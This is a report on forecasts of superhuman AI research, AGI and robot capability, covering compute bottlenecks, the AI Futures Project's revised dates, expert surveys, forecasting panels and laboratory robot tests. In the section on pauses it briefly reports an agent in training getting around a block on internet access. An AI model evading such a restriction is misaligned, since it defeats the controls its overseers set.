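The bottleneck is tighter if labour and compute can hardly replace each other. Suppose research effort *R* is the harmonic mean of labour *N* and compute *E*, both of which start at 1. If *E* stays at 1, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double research effort, because most would be waiting for compute.

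Nobody knows which version is closest to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well each replaces the other, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much faster their teams' work would go with twice the staff or twice the compute.

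Better algorithms may also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would ease the bottleneck, provided that small experiments predict what works in large models. Some evidence suggests they don't. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best improvements appear only at large scale, finding them requires large experiments.

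AI systems that do research also use compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This leaves fewer chips for experiments unless the company buys more.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out a different cause, faster growth in *training* compute. If Tadepalli is right, AI caused less of the acceleration than the 80% METR guessed, and forecasts that start from that guess will give dates that are too early.

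### The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines these ideas in a large simulation in which AI first automates coding, then takes over "research taste" (the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments), and finally improves itself up to superintelligence. According to a later post by the project, the original version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute is needed to automate coding, and therefore when that happens.

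On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. Their main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company has reached when it would rather rely on its AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They used several methods to estimate the date of this milestone.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
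|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per index point, extrapolated | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027, if a software feedback loop takes off without more hardware |
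| Staff's own estimates of their productivity, continued as an exponential | Mid-2028 |

All of Lifland's co-authors now expect an SAR in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Lifland's own median for an SAR had been about 2030, according to a comment of his quoted by thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

The methods are less independent than they look, because several use Anthropic's own figures or METR's analysis of them. Those figures include staff polls and Claude's ratings of its own work. If they overstate AI's contribution at Anthropic, several of the dates move later together.

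The February date needs particular care because it comes from a small share of the model's runs, in which capability was already growing unusually fast. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model with many different parameter values and kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, a speed-up they derive from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later because this ruled out many of the steepest runs.

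Such a surprise can mean that AI is ahead of schedule, that the model is wrong, or that the measurement is too high. Filtering allows only for the first explanation. To see roughly how much the third matters, suppose METR would arrive at a figure like 1.7 with 60% probability if the true speed-up were that high, and with 10% probability if it were well below that. Someone who had given the high speed-up a 4% chance should raise that to 20%, and someone who had given it a 20% chance should raise that to 60%. These probabilities are made up, but they show why people who accept the same report can respond differently. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model and came to no strong conclusions.

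The filtered forecast may also overestimate AI's research taste. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Anthropic's researchers told METR in the same months that people still supplied the promising ideas, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested chose weak experiments. But in an Anthropic test cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That test covers single decisions, which may be easier than steering a project for months.

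The 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress would require AI to make researchers about 2.9 times as productive, assuming research depends equally on labour and experiment compute (*a* = 0.5, with *λ* = 1) and compute grows as before.

Data from other companies suggest slower progress on real work. Naam looks at the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI completes 80% of the time. He finds that this length grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's earlier *AI 2027* scenario would imply. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures.

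In February, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model. It predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, about five years later than the November forecasts. thezvi thinks the revisions go in the right direction but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%. Without a slowdown, thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. Even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

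### From automated research to superintelligence

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) need not be AGI, since it could be better than anyone at designing and training AI systems but still poor at running a hospital or negotiating a lease. thezvi expects top-expert-dominating AI to follow quickly because a company could use the SAR to build better AI in every other field. Lifland and colleagues must often expect the same. For example, if the chance of an SAR in 2027 were 70%, a 35% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 would mean that it follows the SAR by the end of 2027 in half of the cases where an SAR arrives that year.

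This can happen only if the loop keeps going. AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a burst of growth that then ends. If two processes each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for only one of them, training as a whole becomes at most twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a built-in limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

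Better algorithms might also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases. An automated laboratory could then invent excellent methods but have to wait for a larger data centre to benefit from them.

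The gains also have to spread from AI research to other work. Tadepalli thinks people with short and long forecasts disagree mainly about whether this will happen, and METR's report has no evidence on it. A model can practise much of AI research by trial and error, but surgery and diplomacy give few clear results, those results come slowly, and much of what surgeons and diplomats know is not written down. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration confined to work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy.

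The obstacle might also be temporary. People learn new jobs from far fewer examples than AI does, so better learning methods must be possible, and an automated researcher might find them. It might also design realistic practice environments for other fields. How long that takes depends partly on how many physical experiments it requires, since a trial on patients or crops can take months even if the researcher is very capable.

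Superintelligence is a step beyond top-expert-dominating AI. To go far beyond the best people, AI has to keep improving in fields where no human can supply better examples or reliably judge the result. It can do this in chess and parts of mathematics, where the rules determine whether it has succeeded. In management or politics, it would have to learn from outcomes, which are slow to appear and noisy. Davidson's simple model reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only on the assumption that software improvements alone can set off the acceleration.

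### Chips, money and pauses

All these dates also depend on things that no capability trend measures. If experiment compute is the bottleneck, the long-run pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to how fast companies add chips. In the example above, where efficiency grows sixfold a year, halving the growth rate of experiment compute would cut efficiency growth to about 2.4-fold a year. Chips also need power and a site. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion of projects over three years.

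Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, partly because chips have become cheaper and partly because spending has risen. If the cost of the largest training run starts at $10 billion and triples every year, it reaches $270 billion after three years and about $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, after a little more than eight. Spending growth must slow well before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. This limit matters much more for forecasts of AGI in the mid-2030s than for forecasts of AGI in 2027, because companies have already paid for many of the chips that a 2027 system would use.

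Companies and governments can also decide to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training in August and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in late September the company announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading laboratories. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

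A pause of a few weeks hardly matters for a forecast that is uncertain by years. A longer pause may delay AGI by less than the length of the pause, because factories would keep making chips. If the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a company that resumes after six months could have 1.8 times as many chips as before, and rivals that did not pause would have made progress in the meantime. An agreement that also limited chips or experiments would delay AGI more.

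Lifland and colleagues assume no such slowdown in their forecasts, but in the same post they urge the industry to pause or slow down. If the industry does so and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, that will not show whether their forecast was right.

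## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their record

Most published dates for AGI come from people's judgement rather than a model. Surveys and panels combine many judgements into one date, usually the year by which the typical respondent thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI. They use knowledge that nobody has managed to put into a model. But the date depends on who answers and on the exact question, and AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting.

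### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people it had invited by mistake. The combined answers in the analysed replies give high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042.

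The table compares the four rounds. Its respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its 2022 and 2023 dates for all occupations come from Sarma and colleagues.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | At least 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
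| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved 19 years earlier over eight years. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rounds are not perfectly comparable because, according to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts invited researchers from two venues through 2022 and from six since then.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a date of 2060 from a survey in late 2019. The newest AI Impacts date is therefore roughly back to what experts expected in 2013, though for a harder milestone.

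The 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits respondents. The answers are also old, since respondents gave them two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour time horizon.

A more recent poll gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It found that 22.3% think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% think AGI already exists or will by 2031. Cybernews defines AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. This is far easier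 than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. The sample is also small, and nearly two years of progress separate the two surveys, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definition.

In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of respondents think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must therefore believe both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI exists or will come within five years. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. Others may not have noticed the tension between their two answers.

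The surveys contain less about physical work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports that researchers expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031 and surgery by 2053. Language models could write a passable school essay about three years before the predicted date. The dates for the three physical jobs have not yet arrived.

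### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts' survey respondents expect all occupations to be automated decades after all tasks, although the two should happen at nearly the same time. The gap can't simply come from two groups with different opinions, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, considers the possible explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

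One explanation is that the examples respondents saw first influenced their answers. They dated four tasks from a list of 39 before the question about all tasks, and four occupations before the question about all occupations. The occupations included surgeon and AI researcher, both of which they placed later than any of the 39 tasks. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may picture harder work than someone who has just thought about small tasks. The essay proposes testing this by checking whether respondents who happened to get easy tasks also gave earlier dates for all tasks.

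Another difference is that only the question about tasks asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the gap if many researchers expect a catastrophe, but most people probably don't read survey questions that closely. Some respondents may have thought about when firms would replace their workers, although the survey told them to consider only what is feasible.

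Even for a single milestone, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others for the years by which that chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the first three rounds, answers to the first question implied dates about 20 years later than answers to the second. AI developments between 2016 and 2024 shifted forecasts by about as much.

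The surveys still have some value, but a single year taken from them is misleading. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both milestones from the 2023 round and recommends giving a range instead. In the pooled forecast, researchers see a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Anyone who quotes only the 2042 figure from the newest round is in effect assuming that the researchers who answered about tasks understood the question better than those who answered about occupations.

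### The LEAP panel

LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, which can show whether individuals change their minds. It includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, also with an 80% chance that it happens.

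The 2050 date is easy to misread because of the condition. To remove it, one multiplies each figure by 0.8, which gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

On average, LEAP's experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have had at least as much impact as agriculture did. This is well above the 20% they give for AGI, so some apparently expect AI to transform society without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI. Among panelists who had answered the same question nine months earlier, expectations of AI's impact had risen, about twice as much for superforecasters as for experts.

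The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the same split held for AGI dates, relying only on the panel's best expert would still leave about 70% of the standard deviation (√0.5 ≈ 0.71).

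An earlier LEAP question shows how hard it is to word these surveys well. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that they are forecasts of how the panel will vote. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress and thinks that everyone will agree afterwards about what happened. Most likely, almost nobody will choose "rapid", so she might answer 5%. Another expert may be certain that progress will end up midway between moderate and rapid, expect the panel to split, and answer 50%. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that it corrected its report. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability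 that a majority will agree.

LEAP's 2030 scenarios also mention robots. In the slowest, autonomous systems in advanced factories do specific, repetitive tasks that need precision but little adaptability, such as handling silicon wafers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) argues that this scenario as a whole is already extremely aggressive, which leaves no good option for anyone who expects less progress. The AGI question covers only non-physical work, so its 2050 median is not a forecast of when robots will do a large share of physical work.

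### Metaculus and forecasters who publish their own dates

Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their answers at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's AGI forecasts, including the one for the question with a robotics threshold, had fallen from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, which would mean 2030. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the robotics question, with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, with about 1,800. The forecast for the robotics question had therefore moved about two years further into the future, over a period in which AI systems improved faster than most people had predicted.

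Individual forecasters have also moved their dates back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that the dates published by well-known forecasters generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier, but from January to April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The *AI 2027* team's dates changed in much the same way. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in its November forecasts, and Mother Jones quotes its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, as now expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

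Such reversals are not necessarily a fault. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might give later, weighted by how likely she is to give each. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and knows that next month's test results will move her to either 50% or 30%. If she thinks 50% is more likely, she should already be above 40%. Good forecasters should therefore expect to revise their probabilities sometimes up and sometimes down.

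Repeated changes in the same direction are more suspicious, because they suggest that forecasters keep underreacting to news. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which AI is expected to be able to do all tasks has moved earlier in every round. But there have been only three changes, one of just two years, and each round had different respondents.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from roughly the past 18 months with what happened, including his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of LEAP. LiveCodeBench Pro, one of the tests in the table, covers competitive programming.

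| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, higher than most: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd, well above average: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
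| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. This rule may not work for longer forecasts, because the range can become too wide to be useful. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI in one to four years, which the rule would stretch to one to 12 years.

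The table is less damning than it looks because its five rows are not independent, and one wrong guess about the overall pace of progress can easily make all five forecasts wrong. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the two. That was reasonable, but the fast pace lasted, and his forecasts were too slow on several measures at once.

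This excuse is weaker for LEAP's forecasts of spring 2026, because the faster pace had lasted two years by then. The institute told panelists that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than even the 196-day average since 2019. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

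The median expert also didn't expect AI to reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more until 2030, and the median superforecaster until 2028. Going from a 1.5-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete by August 2027 at 196 days per doubling, or by November 2026 at 89 days. Tasks of eight hours or more are longer than eight hours on average, which explains a little of the gap between the forecasts and these dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organises LEAP, says in a post on another wave, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

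#### Mathematics

Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics by the widest margin. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached it in July 2025. One such miss is weak evidence against the forecasters, because some unlikely events should happen among the tournament's 172 questions. It does favour the experts over the superforecasters, because the experts gave the actual result nearly four times the probability.

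Later forecasts did no better. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and doing so could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, in a July 2025 forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

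The survey's date of 2054 for solving a Millennium problem is also strange because it is 12 years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. Few respondents answered both questions, and it is possible that no human could ever solve the remaining problems. Still, researchers as a group seem to have thought that solving one would take more than AGI. If the OpenAI proof holds, AI solved one while still failing at a good deal of ordinary work, and researchers were wrong about the order of events as well as the pace.

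#### *AI 2027* and the economy

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has held up better than most forecasts. Events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, according to the project's own grading, which Todd cites. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after its start would happen about three to ten months late. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual revenue at that time was about $65 billion a year.

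The grade for *AI 2027* was self-assigned and, more seriously, covers only the early part of the scenario. The later part depends on AI speeding up its own development until it becomes superintelligent. Someone could get the first 18 months nearly right by extending the recent trend and still be completely wrong about the later part. *AI 2027* also described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later.

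Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects more accurately than its benchmark scores. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that it has had none. This fits the trials and adoption figures described earlier, in which capabilities grew much faster than finished output.

### Forecasts of AGI itself

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A forecaster who makes 100 predictions about next year's test scores soon learns whether events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can learn this about their forecasts of AGI dates, because AGI as defined here has not arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts and concludes that none seems especially reliable, and that they neither establish nor rule out AGI soon.

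The existing record is biased because, until AGI arrives, only dates that were too early can have failed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A forecast of 2090 may be far more wrong than his, but we would not know it yet. Simon's failure shows that a leading expert can be badly overconfident. Failures like his are often cited as evidence that experts expect AGI too early, but they leave open whether today's forecasts are too early or too late.

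Experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks, but how much this should change their AGI dates depends on how they arrived at them. Suppose an expert in 2026 puts AGI in 2050 because she thinks current methods will get there at a certain pace. If progress turns out to be twice as fast, her date should move to 2038. But if she expects to wait 20 years for a new idea and then spend four years applying it, doubling the pace of that work only moves her date to 2048, unless AI also helps to find the idea sooner. About half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think a fundamental breakthrough is needed, so the correction might be small for many of them.

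The surprise in mathematics is ambiguous in the same way. It suggests that AI is improving faster than experts thought, and so that AGI is closer. But it also suggests that a system can do some of the hardest intellectual work without being AGI, so the remaining distance may be longer than it seemed. Experts should revise their estimates of both the pace and the remaining distance.

Some forecasts, such as the State of AI Report's "AGI 2027", can never be scored as right or wrong because they do not define AGI. This is a real problem, since over a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI already exists. LEAP's question and the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher are far easier to score, even if people will argue about borderline cases.

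Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to prepare for several possible futures rather than to settle on one date. They also suggest observable events that should make people revise long forecasts, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or the automation of more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened. The longest reported time horizon is about a work week, and Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of AI research. Both figures would have to grow roughly two- to threefold to reach these thresholds, which could take less than a year at recent rates.

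## Laboratory tests of robots that learn

Surveys contain little about robots, and AI researchers' forecasts for truck driving, retail work and surgery are ten years old. Laboratory tests show more directly what robots can do now, how often they succeed and how long they take. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one task in a fixed setting. Several companies now train robots in much the same way as language models, on large collections of examples, hoping that one model will handle almost any task on almost any robot.

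### How a robot model works

A robot foundation model is a neural network that learns from many tasks before anyone adapts it to a particular job. One common kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. The San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence released one called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it controls a robot:

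1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, film the scene. The model receives their images, some frames from the past few seconds, and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It also receives the task in words, such as "peel vegetables", and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler". A planning model or a person supplies the step.
3. An image generator can add a picture of what the scene should look like shortly afterwards, for example with the gripper closed around the peeler.
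4. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, based on Google's Gemma 3, interprets the images and text. A smaller network then produces 50 small movement commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model works out new ones from newer images.

π0.7 learned from people's demonstrations on robots, videos of people doing tasks, material from the web, and robots' own earlier attempts. Many of those attempts were clumsy or failed, and a model that simply imitated them would be clumsy too. Physical Intelligence therefore labels the attempts with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and at test time it requests quality 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues left out either the labels or the robots' own attempts, the model did worse on every task they compared.

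Other companies use different data. Skild AI trains on huge simulations of many kinds of robot, and 1X derives movements from a model that generates video, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

### What the companies report

Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested the company's π0.7 model on espresso making, box building and laundry folding, which were all in its training data. It did about as well as earlier models that the company had trained specifically for each task, and it was faster at boxes and laundry. They also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, where they gave it three- to six-step instructions for jobs such as tidying and wiping up spills. It followed these instructions much more reliably than the company's earlier models did.

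Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.7* (2026), describes two harder tests. In one, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded as often as expert operators steering those arms through the task for the first time. In the other, it had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 5% of the time without instructions and 95% when people guided it.

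Physical Intelligence later found two episodes in the training data in which a robot closed an air fryer, so the appliance wasn't completely new to the model. Exame adds that π0.7 can't make toast from a single command, and that outsiders can hardly check the company's claims because the field has no widely accepted standard test.

Generalist, founded by former Google DeepMind scientists, emphasizes the quantity of data more. Much of its data comes from people doing ordinary tasks with handheld grippers. In late 2025, Generalist claimed in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robot models, like language models, improve predictably with more data and computing power. Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that the company had over 500,000 hours of data by April 2026. Generalist says that its GEN-1 model, released that month, succeeded 99% of the time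 on simple tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models. GEN-1 needed an hour of robot data for each result and was about three times as fast as other robots.

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a newer model that lets a robot attempt a task, such as opening a zip, after a person demonstrates it once for 3 to 12 seconds. Without further training, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks. Ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task raised the average to 83%.

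GEN-1.5 can also improvise. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it did the same with a banana. When it had only a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Nobody had demonstrated either action. Li reports that Ted Xiao, who used to work on Google's Gemini Robotics, calls learning from one demonstration the "holy grail" of robotics and considers GEN-1.5 the best result so far.

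A company's claim of near-perfect success is more convincing when it rests on more attempts. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for the GEN-1 project, reports more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without human intervention. If a robot succeeds *n* times in a row, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The results suggest a failure rate below about 0.2% for block stacking and 1.5% for box folding.

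Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence task by task up to February 2026. The table lists some of the results they found, most of which come from the companies' own demonstrations.

| Robot | Task | Success rate | Speed compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Warehouse picking and unloading | Over 99%, according to interviews with roboticists | Similar or faster |
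| Figure's humanoid | Sorting packages for an hour | 95% | About 4 times slower |
| ByteDance's GR-RL | Threading shoelaces | 83% | About 5 times slower |
| Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics" entries | Turning a key and other difficult household tasks | 52% on average | About 5 times slower with the key |

They also report that Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them. No robot had tried to connect the cables inside the case, where there is little room to move or see. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations use robots given extra training for one task in one setting, and they warn against assuming that the skill transfers. Laundry and tidying were the main exceptions, because Physical Intelligence's models had managed both in unfamiliar homes.

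Robots still normally need preparation for each task. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt its latest models. These companies collect demonstrations, train the model, test the robot and use its failures to decide what to collect next. One company, Almond, needed four days of this before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers, small parts that go into the same robot. That is quick by the standards of factory automation, but the robot is still far from being able to start any new job on arrival.

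### Results from shared tests

Several academic tests include Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), it took meat off a grill and placed wine on a rack in every attempt. It failed every attempt to put a square ring on a peg, stack cups on a holder or fit a shape into a shape sorter, although its training included these tasks. On tasks that were not in its training, its average success rate was 24%.

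Results also depend on how long and varied the tasks are. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites Stanford's AI Index for two simulated tests. By early 2026, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time on RLBench, which uses fairly short tasks in a controlled setting. The best team on BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 realistic household activities, completed the full task only 12.4% of the time. The headline's 88% is the failure rate in that second simulation, which involved no physical humanoid, so it doesn't measure how often robots fail in real homes. Real homes could be harder, because simulations simplify how cloth, liquids and loose objects behave.

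### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because each step is another chance to fail. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

If clearing a kitchen takes 50 steps, a robot that completes 99% of its steps would therefore fail about four times out of ten. By the same formula, a 12.4% success rate on 20-step activities would correspond to 90% success per step. A robot can thus have fairly good individual skills and still score low on long household tasks.

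Steps are not independent, and a robot can often try again. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 61% to 95%. This makes recovery one of the most valuable skills in the newest models. GEN-1.5 recovers from some mistakes without having been shown how, although the tests that produced its 59% and 83% results were short. A robot can't correct some mistakes, such as breaking a glass.

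How much reliability a job needs depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a warehouse robot picks 500 items an hour and a person has to help whenever it fails. At 99% success it needs help five times an hour, and at 99.9% once every two hours, so one person could look after many more robots. According to The Robot Report, Generalist itself cautions that robots must succeed more than 99% of the time to be useful for some tasks.

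Slowness is easier to tolerate. Rivière and Denain say typical robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. In a day it would do as much as a person does in 2 to 6.7 hours, which is less than a normal shift but might still be worth paying for. A household robot could be slower still if it works while everyone is out.

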